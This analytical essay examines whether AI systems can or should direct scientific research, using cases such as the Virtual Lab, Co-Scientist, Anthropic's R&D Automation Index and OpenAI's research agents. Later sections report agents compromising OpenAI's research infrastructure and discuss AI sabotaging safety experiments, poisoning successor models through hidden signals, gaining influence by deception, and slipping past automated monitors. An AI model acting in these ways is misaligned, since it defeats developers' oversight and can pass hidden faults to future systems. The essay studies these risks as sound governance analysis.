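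That figure doesn't measure rule-breaking, because many authors didn't use AI and some journals don't require them to report every use. An earlier Springer Nature policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted copy editing, for example. The American Association for Cancer Research is a better comparison, because it requires disclosure and ran a detector on its submissions. In September 2025 *Nature* reported that the detector had found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI.

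ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances. Authors still have little incentive to disclose it if doing so makes reviewers suspicious and hiding it rarely has consequences. Bianchi and colleagues say that researchers often hide how they use AI.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial AI-text detector they tested made almost no mistakes, while an open-source one performed far worse. Even a good detector can harm many honest applicants when a funder uses it on a large scale. Suppose AI substantially developed 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1,040 applications, 90 of them from scientists who followed the rule.

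A more basic difficulty is that detectors analyse wording, while NIH's rule is about ideas. A detector might flag a scientist who had AI write up her own experiment and clear one who took her hypothesis from an AI-generated list. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) warns that editors may be unable to tell whether an author edited an AI draft or AI edited the author's. Better detectors would not show who first thought of an experiment, though saved prompts and dated notes might.

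Long before AI, researchers were listing people as authors who had contributed little. Wislar and colleagues (2011) surveyed authors in six leading medical journals and found that about 18% of articles had an honorary author, meaning a named author who didn't meet the conditions for authorship. AI makes the practice easier because, when a system does the work, there is no uncredited researcher with a career to protect and a reason to report it.

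The human-only rule is probably enforced best for patents, although the USPTO rarely questions who is named as inventor. A drug patent can be worth billions, so a rival has a strong reason to challenge it in court, while very few journal articles have an opponent with that much money at stake. The rival's lawyers can demand the laboratory's notebooks and prompts, and if those show that the named inventor only asked an AI a question, the owner could lose the patent.

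### Whether responsibility requires understanding

Some people defend these rules by arguing that nobody can answer for work they don't understand. Suppose a reader asks why a medical paper excluded twelve patients. An author who understands the analysis can give the reason and, if she sees it was a bad one, correct the result. If the author merely passed on an AI system's analysis, she can apologise or withdraw the paper, but she can't explain the exclusions.

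The usual reply is that heads of large human teams also sign for work they haven't checked. In 2015 a paper by two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, estimated the mass of the Higgs boson and listed 5,154 authors. No one could have checked every part of that work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors doesn't ask authors to do that. It says they should be able to identify which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of each other's contributions.

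Universities can also hold leaders responsible for things they didn't know. Marc Tessier-Lavigne resigned as president of Stanford in 2023 after an investigation found manipulated data in papers from laboratories he had run. The investigators didn't find that he had known about the manipulation at the time, but they criticised him for failing to correct the scientific record decisively once he learned of problems.

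This reply refutes the claim that an author must understand everything she signs, but not the weaker claim that someone on the team should understand each part. A physicist at CERN who can't explain how a detector was calibrated can find the colleague who did it. That colleague knows things the team leader doesn't and has a reputation to lose. If an AI system did the calibration and nobody followed its work, the leader can question only the system. It may give a fluent explanation that doesn't match what it did, and no one on the team knows enough to notice.

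Checking can sometimes replace understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that no person could realistically have worked through by hand. Other mathematicians could repeat the check with a different program. A chemist can also test a molecule without knowing why an AI system proposed it. It's much harder to find a separate test for decisions such as which patients to exclude or which question deserves five years of funding. The argument from understanding is therefore strongest for decisions that direct research.

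Basing authorship on understanding could count against reserving it for people. If an AI system understood a study better than anyone on the team, it would be the best one to answer readers' questions, and a rule based only on understanding would make it an author. ICMJE and COPE would still refuse because they require someone who can take responsibility for the work, although that requirement doesn't ensure that anyone can explain it.

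Journals could narrow that gap by asking authors to name a person who can explain each main step, and to mark any step that nobody can explain. Bianchi and colleagues recommend a checklist of human and AI involvement at every stage. Their checklist records who did the work, so it would need a column for who understands it.

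## Research projects directed by an AI principal investigator

NIH reserves the title of principal investigator for people, but it can't ensure that they direct the research. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025, a language model acts as principal investigator and leads a team of other AI agents. The agents designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins that could one day help to treat an infection. Stanford University (2025) presents the project as a search for a better COVID-19 vaccine that took the agents only a few days, but nanobodies aren't a vaccine.

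### How the Virtual Lab works

According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job*, a human researcher proposes a question and creates the AI principal investigator, or PI agent, which then assembles and directs the team. The team for this project included an immunologist, a machine-learning specialist and a computational biologist, all of them language-model agents. Recruiting an agent takes little more than describing its job, so a bad choice by the PI agent wastes some computing time rather than the several years of salary that a human investigator may waste.

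The software's documentation, *Virtual Lab*, describes team meetings, in which all the agents discuss an agenda set by the human, and individual meetings, in which the human works with one agent on a particular task. Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate* explains that the human has to specify the agenda and the number of rounds of discussion for each meeting. The human can also add scientific papers, or questions that the agents must answer by the end. The PI agent synthesizes the discussion. A critic agent looks for mistakes, and Zou told CZ Biohub that it was "quite essential" and reduced the number of things the other agents made up.

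The agents chose nanobodies over ordinary antibodies because nanobodies are smaller and easier to design on a computer, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*. An editorial by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, describes the rest of the method. The agents started with four known nanobodies and changed them a little at a time. One program estimated whether each mutation was biologically plausible, another predicted how the mutated nanobody would fit against the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein, and a third estimated how tightly it would bind. The agents combined the results into one score and used it to select 92 designs.

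People then made the nanobodies and tested them. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them in soluble form, so the mutations hadn't ruined the proteins. Two of the 92 gained the ability to bind to recent variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1. Binding to a virus doesn't necessarily stop it from infecting cells, and Kim and colleagues say the nanobodies still have to be tested for that and for safety. The two successes also don't show that the PI agent led well, because no human team did the same task for comparison.

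Human researchers wrote only about 1% of the words in the meetings. That figure says little about who was in charge, since a short agenda can determine what the next ten thousand words are about. Going through the decisions one by one is more informative:

| Decision | Who made it | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| To look for something that binds to the new variants | People | None |
| What each meeting should discuss | People | None |
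| Which specialists to recruit | PI agent | Directing |
| Nanobodies or antibodies, and whether to modify existing ones | Agents | Directing |
| Which programs to use and how to weigh their scores | Agents | Directing |
| Which 92 designs to put forward | Agents | Directing |
| Whether to make and test those designs | People | Assistive |

The agents therefore directed the middle of the project, while people controlled the beginning and the end. CZ Biohub adds that the human researchers "offered guidance at key moments". A few remarks at those moments could have changed the result, so the division of control may be less clear than it looks in the table.

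### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist leaves more of the directing to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a system in which a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and adds any constraints. AI agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs through simulated debates. The winner of each debate gains rating points, as in chess, and another agent refines the highest-rated hypotheses. The scientist can add her own ideas or change direction at any time.

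Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) calls the system a partner and makes users responsible for any decisions they base on its output. *Nature* published the research in May 2026, together with a paper on a similar system called Robin. According to Nature Asia, both teams said a scientist would always be in the loop.

The published version includes laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's ideas. The system looked for approved drugs that could be reused against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists read its 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five to test, of which three slowed the growth of cancer cells. The researchers then asked it for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth in one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-cancerous cells. But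 two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to treat them would have harmed the non-cancerous cells first.

Experts selected three of the targets that Co-Scientist proposed for liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers. Co-Scientist also took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its proposal matched a discovery that another team had made but not yet published. This is impressive, but the team had chosen a question that it knew had an answer, and choosing such a question is a large part of research.

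In August 2026 Google went further by connecting Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor, and the system designed a way to make a thin, layered material (Schmidgall et al., 2026, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). As laboratories automate, the AI system could also take over some of the decisions about what to test that people made in the leukaemia study.

Co-Scientist had an assistive role in all three medical and biological projects, because people set the goal and chose what to test. But the specialists who chose five drugs saw only 30 suggestions from a search that covered 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer. They could judge those 30 well but knew nothing about a promising candidate that the system had ranked 31st. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the system had some real authority over the shortlist, and the specialists had both formal and real authority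 over the final choice.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model normally receives. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

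The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

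The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and their conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, said the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals without success and concluding that no useful ones existed. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

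Most of these faults came from poor direction of the work. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. A human researcher might have started again, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. In the Virtual Lab, people set a new agenda for every meeting, which may have prevented this kind of drift.

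Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail both times in about 5% of such pairs (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so the verdicts alone don't rule out a fairly high success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No human team tried to answer the same questions in six days.

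The recurring mistakes are stronger evidence than the two verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues saw most of them again when they gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. That agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

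### Who found the enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company said Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The scientists had asked Claude to search a huge collection of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

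About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours narrowing more than 200,000 genes to 20 promising ones. One agent noticed a short, repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents decided which leads to pursue and that people did all the laboratory experiments. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

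A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude for much of that work and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Anthropic's agents had supported their finding with data from a 2022 experiment. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared the unpublished results with Claude.

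Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence.

If Anthropic is right, the agents found the pattern independently. If Claude had learned of it from Mestre, his work partly directed the search, although neither he nor Anthropic's scientists intended it to. The starting examples could also have steered the agents. Anthropic's scientists gave them five enzymes to start from, and someone who had heard about Mestre's work could have chosen ones that pointed in the right direction, perhaps without realising it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew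 about these systems. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the examples this way, but outsiders can't rule it out because Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts.

Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing the prompts, the reasons for choosing the five examples, and the logs that show how the agents narrowed the list. Independent researchers could also repeat the search with another company's model, as long as the model was trained before the announcement and Mestre had never shared his work with it. If that model found the same pattern, there would be less reason to suspect a leak. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be worse at biology.

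The people who keep these records often have an interest in what they show. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and benefits if Claude seems to have led the work. A company that wants a patent has the opposite incentive, because it needs a human inventor. Enforcing a rule that only people may direct research would depend on the same records, and few laboratories have a competitor like Mestre who knows enough to question those records.

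### The argument from choice of problems

Many people who accept that AI can run experiments still want human scientists to choose the problems, partly because they expect people to choose better. An experienced researcher may sense that a question is ready for an answer, or that a fashionable topic is a dead end. This argument depends on people being better than AI at choosing problems, which could change as models improve.

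The other reason is that research uses public money and changes people's lives, so people should decide what it investigates. Whether to spend more on malaria or on baldness depends partly on how much each matters to us, and even a model that predicted the results perfectly would not settle that. But this argument supports human control over priorities more than it supports a human principal investigator, since a health ministry could choose malaria and have an AI system lead the project.

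In practice it is hard to separate choosing a problem from researching it, because the question often changes during the research. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, people asked for a method of detecting changes in data, and the agent wrote a paper arguing that methods of the kind it had tried wouldn't work. Sometimes that is the right answer. But whoever can replace the question has some control over the choice of problem, and a ministry that reads only the final report may not notice the change until the money has been spent.

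### How well models and people judge research ideas

Models seem to be better at producing attractive ideas than at recognising good ones. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out one idea about language models, which came from either an expert or an AI system. Reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the AI system's ideas as more novel. Once the researchers had done the work, ratings fell much further for the AI system's ideas than for the experts', and the AI system's advantage disappeared. The result also reflects badly on the human reviewers, who had overrated the proposals.

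Training can make models much better at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed models and human experts pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better in tests. On ideas about language processing, a model they had trained for the task and connected to a search of earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, and standard models without the special training also did no better than chance. The task was to predict which method would score higher, so the results don't show whether the model could tell which questions were worth asking.

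The evidence on Co-Scientist is weaker than it first appears. Experts ranked its answers to 11 research problems against those of three ordinary models. Gottweis and colleagues report that the experts preferred Co-Scientist, but its average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the four systems were ranked at random. The models compared are also long out of date.

In 2026 Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts but were too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool even recommended accepting some early drafts. Because both final papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

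People who oppose reserving this work for humans can reply that human panels aren't very good either. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the conference had accepted a quarter of submissions at random, that share would have been about three-quarters, so the committees did better than chance but were far from reliable.

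Studies give mixed evidence on how well reviewers judge grant applications. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded and found that a review score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, even after accounting for the applicant's record. Panels therefore seem to have some useful knowledge, although citations are an imperfect measure of value and the study did not cover applications that NIH rejected.

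This reply weakens the claim that people choose better, but it doesn't show that a model should replace them. When panels are unreliable, one may fund a proposal that another rejected. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 25% chance of being funded by each panel. If the panels judge independently, a scientist who applies to four of them has about a 68% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75⁴). If all four funders use the same model and it rates the proposal poorly, all four will reject it.

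### What science might gain or lose

AI leadership would probably speed up the early stages of research. The Virtual Lab's agents designed their nanobodies in days, but people still had to make and test them. John Pak, whose laboratory did the testing, told Lab Manager that the system "gave us more work, in a sense", because it produced more ideas to test. When ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them, deciding which to reject becomes a larger part of the leader's job.

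Co-Scientist's developers, Gottweis and colleagues, warn that systems like it might also make research directions more alike. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has few records of failed experiments, so it may favour topics that are already well covered. One of its agents groups similar hypotheses to keep the search broad, but this can't supply unpublished evidence.

A study of 41 million papers gives some reason to worry that AI principal investigators would narrow the range of research. Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5% smaller (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). These scientists mostly used AI as a tool and still chose their own problems, perhaps partly because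 those problems had plenty of data. An AI principal investigator might also favor such problems, or might not, since it has no career to advance by publishing quickly.

AI-directed research could benefit science most on neglected questions. Zou told the science magazine Shaastra that he wanted the Virtual Lab to "tackle all these projects I don't have time to do". A rare disease might merit a week of computing even if a professor could never justify spending five years on it. Kim and colleagues also expect such systems to help smaller institutions that can't afford a full team of specialists. But research on a rare disease would still need patients' samples, laboratory tests and eventually a clinical trial, and whoever controls the funding for that work would decide whether anyone acted on the agents' ideas.

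## Who directs research inside the AI developers

The Virtual Lab and Co-Scientist papers described who did what in individual projects. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for their research as a whole. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does, and OpenAI described how its researchers use agents. Both companies use AI to build better AI, so a mistake about who is in charge could affect every later model.

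### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
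| AL1, marginal | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Work as they did before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
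| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels of AI contribution.

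By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. At that level, Mint explains, a system would identify a problem, then devise, test and deploy a solution without anyone's involvement.

An AI that "leads" a task at AL4 is not necessarily directing research, because a person still makes the request and approves the result. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing and accepts its fix, Claude has led that task, although she set the goal. Claude would be directing research if its task were to decide which runs to start or abandon. Epoch AI's list has a category for such decisions, but a single figure of 26% combines them with debugging.

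Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even a fairly good rater could distort the total. If Claude really led 20% of tasks and the rater was right 90% of the time, it would correctly count 18% of all tasks as led by Claude and wrongly add another 8%, giving 26%. The same rater would have reported about 10% in February, when the true figure was close to zero. So if Anthropic rated both months the same way, such errors can't explain much of the rise.

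The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Projections of the rise are uncertain because two measurements, 1% and 26%, are too few to determine the shape of the curve. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches 95% by about March 2027. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to hand over.

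### The scale as a legal boundary

Suppose a legislature let AI systems reach AL3 in decisions about which models to train, but not AL4. People direct the work closely at AL3 and only supervise it at AL4. A company could split one long request into five short ones and claim AL3, even if nobody thought harder about the result. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", which is acceptable in a research tool but would be a serious weakness in a rule with penalties.

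Regulators use a similar scale for cars. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle, for example, refers to the industry's levels of driving automation. But a car's level depends largely on its design, including whether the driver must be ready to take over. In a research company, the same model can work at AL2 for one scientist and at AL4 for another.

The law would also change which ratings companies want. Anthropic may benefit now if Claude appears to do a lot of its research. If an AL4 rating carried a fine, the company would want lower ratings, and its own model assigns them.

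A cap on the overall percentage would be even easier to get around. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, choosing the next model to train would make up about 0.26% of the index, so a company could hand that decision to an agent and hardly change its score.

The scale would work better as a trigger for inspection than as the basis for an outright ban. A rule could require developers to notify a regulator when an AI system reaches AL4 on any task that involves choosing projects or allocating computing power, and outsiders could re-rate a sample of the records. A ban would be clearer if it used a short list of specific decisions instead of a level.

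### What OpenAI keeps for people

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. These tasks make up most of directing research, but OpenAI doesn't promise that people will keep doing them.

By its own assessment, OpenAI has also met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman set both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

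Judging by the company's figures, agents do a great deal of work but still need help. By mid-August, they were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents completed the remaining large minority alone. The figure excludes failed tasks, and an intervention could be anything from fixing a password to changing the goal.

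OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort what its agents wrote, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is consistent with people setting the priorities, but it's weak evidence, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence and need thousands of lines to code its replacement.

Better evidence about Anthropic came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Staff told METR that the benefit came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI making advances on its own. So people probably still direct the most important research at both companies, but at Anthropic they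 have to make decisions about models that are improving about twice as fast as before.

### Models that shape their successors

A bad decision by Luna in San Francisco leaves one shop with too many candles. Mistakes in AI research can spread further, because a model that helps to build the next one might write its training examples, design its tests and interpret the results. If it does any of these badly, the next model may inherit the fault and pass it on when it helps to build a third. This could happen without any intent to harm, for example if the first model favors answers that resemble its own.

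An AI that directs research might also have aims that its developers don't want. astrangeattractor warns in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of future models. Such poisoning could be hard to detect by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or closely related versions, so it might not occur in a successor trained from scratch.

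Small risks could add up over several generations of models. If each new model had a 2% chance of acquiring an unwanted aim that nobody noticed, and passed on any aim it had, the chance of having one would be about 18% for the tenth model (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33% for the twentieth. This assumes that developers never get better at finding such aims and never remove one. OpenAI hopes developers will improve, because an automated researcher could also work on safety.

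This argument gives a strong reason to check what passes from one model to the next, but a weaker reason to require a person to do the checking. A scientist reading the lists of numbers wouldn't have found any sign of owls in them. Tests written by another company's model might catch more, as long as that model didn't share the first one's faults. People are most clearly needed to decide which aims are unwanted and whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

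### Many small delegations

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these functions, they lose that reason to care what people want. Each replacement may look sensible, but the losses of human influence reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

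The paper is about whole societies, but something similar could happen inside a laboratory. AI could end up in charge of the research agenda without anyone having decided that it should be. Researchers might first let agents write code, then let them choose the settings for an experiment, then ask them to rank the next fifty experiments and approve the top ten.

Dependence on staff also gives researchers some power over their employer. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). A researcher's departure slows the company down if agents can't do her work. Once they can, her departure can still embarrass the company but no longer slows it down.

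Anthropic has sketched a scenario in which efficiency keeps rising and people retain control over the direction. The Decoder reports that a company of 100 people in this scenario might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the higher figure, each person would direct the equivalent of 1,000 workers and could give each of them 2.4 minutes in a 40-hour week. She would keep formal authority over all of their work but, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, would have independent information about very little of it.

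One published objection is that AI systems that do what their users want would prevent this loss of control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a version of this objection in 2021 in reply to a similar story by Andrew Critch. If everyone had a capable assistant that was on their side, the assistant could warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. On this view, the danger comes mainly from systems that don't serve their users, so the priority should be to fix those systems.

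Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and supervising it to become a growing part of people's jobs, because companies lose money when they can't control their systems. The 2026 figures suggest that AI developers, at least, are handing work to AI faster than this account implies. But the developers also seem to be putting more effort into supervision. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every agent action, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000.

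Most of that supervision is automatic. A second Anthropic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 reach a human. This may be a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but it might not reveal that agents had gradually taken over the choice of experiments, since no single transcript would look alarming.

Christiano's objection is stronger, but a warning is useful only if someone is in a position to act on it. If a researcher's assistant told her that people were losing control of the agenda, she might agree but still worry that slowing down would let a rival overtake her company.

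### Competition between automated firms

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch imagines companies that automate their management because it makes them faster, and competitors that follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and people can no longer tell whether the results are good for them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, though no board wanted this. Critch stresses that the process doesn't depend on any particular company, because if one refuses to automate, another takes its place.

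Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that things vary, that they pass on their features, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers copy successful designs and abandon the rest. He expects that companies under pressure will give AI more and more autonomy, and that the most widespread systems will be those that are good at gaining influence, including by deception.

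Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development so far is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild. Breeders have produced friendly animals by choosing which ones reproduce, and developers can likewise select for systems that cooperate. This argument would fail if AI systems chose which designs to copy, which is a good reason to keep that decision with people.

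Competition can also reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept going. The comparison fits accidents that customers can see and blame on one company, but it fits less well if the damage appears years later or affects everyone regardless of which company was careless.

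Developers describe the pressure themselves. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company proposed a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others had too. A statement that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, printed in his newsletter says companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". These remarks fit Critch's account, though they also give each company an excuse to carry on.

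### What happened when developers slowed down

OpenAI has slowed down on its own. In July 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of possible cyber capabilities. One would not expect this from a strict reading of Critch or Hendrycks. But OpenAI acted after an accident and a specific warning, which is easier than slowing down because of a risk that hasn't yet appeared.

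OpenAI also reported that in the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use in the projects it analysed dropped by only about 2%, because researchers put most of the freed computing power to other uses. This shift resembles Critch's process on a small scale, although the restrictions may have been intended to move work to less dangerous models.

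Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for regulation and a slowdown across the industry. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought companies would pace AI safely on their own, that Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators, and that President Trump rejected new rules. Amodei may well be sincere, but Anthropic hadn't slowed down. METR was assessing the company during the same period and found that its progress had roughly doubled.

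Whether outside checks could change this depends on what developers want. Suppose two companies each decide whether to wait for people to make the important research decisions. The numbers show how much one company values each outcome:

| | The other company waits | The other company doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 3 | 0 |
| It doesn't wait, and prefers a careful industry to winning | 2 | 1 |
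| It doesn't wait, and prefers winning | 4 | 1 |

A company that prefers a careful industry will wait if it thinks the other company is more than 50% likely to wait, so evaluators who confirm that the other is waiting could be enough. A company that prefers winning does better by not waiting, whatever the other does. Verification alone wouldn't change its decision, but a penalty greater than 1 would. The developers talk as if they prefer a careful industry, but nobody can be sure until they have to give something up. Trump's position makes an American penalty unlikely for now.

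Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on the company's progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepting that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Pachocki suggests that developers use it to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Altman hopes the field can agree on common limits, and also points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and varies with the data and with how a company divides up text. Perplexity might help show how fast a company is progressing, but not whether people chose the direction of its research.

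### Embedded evaluators and the METR assessment

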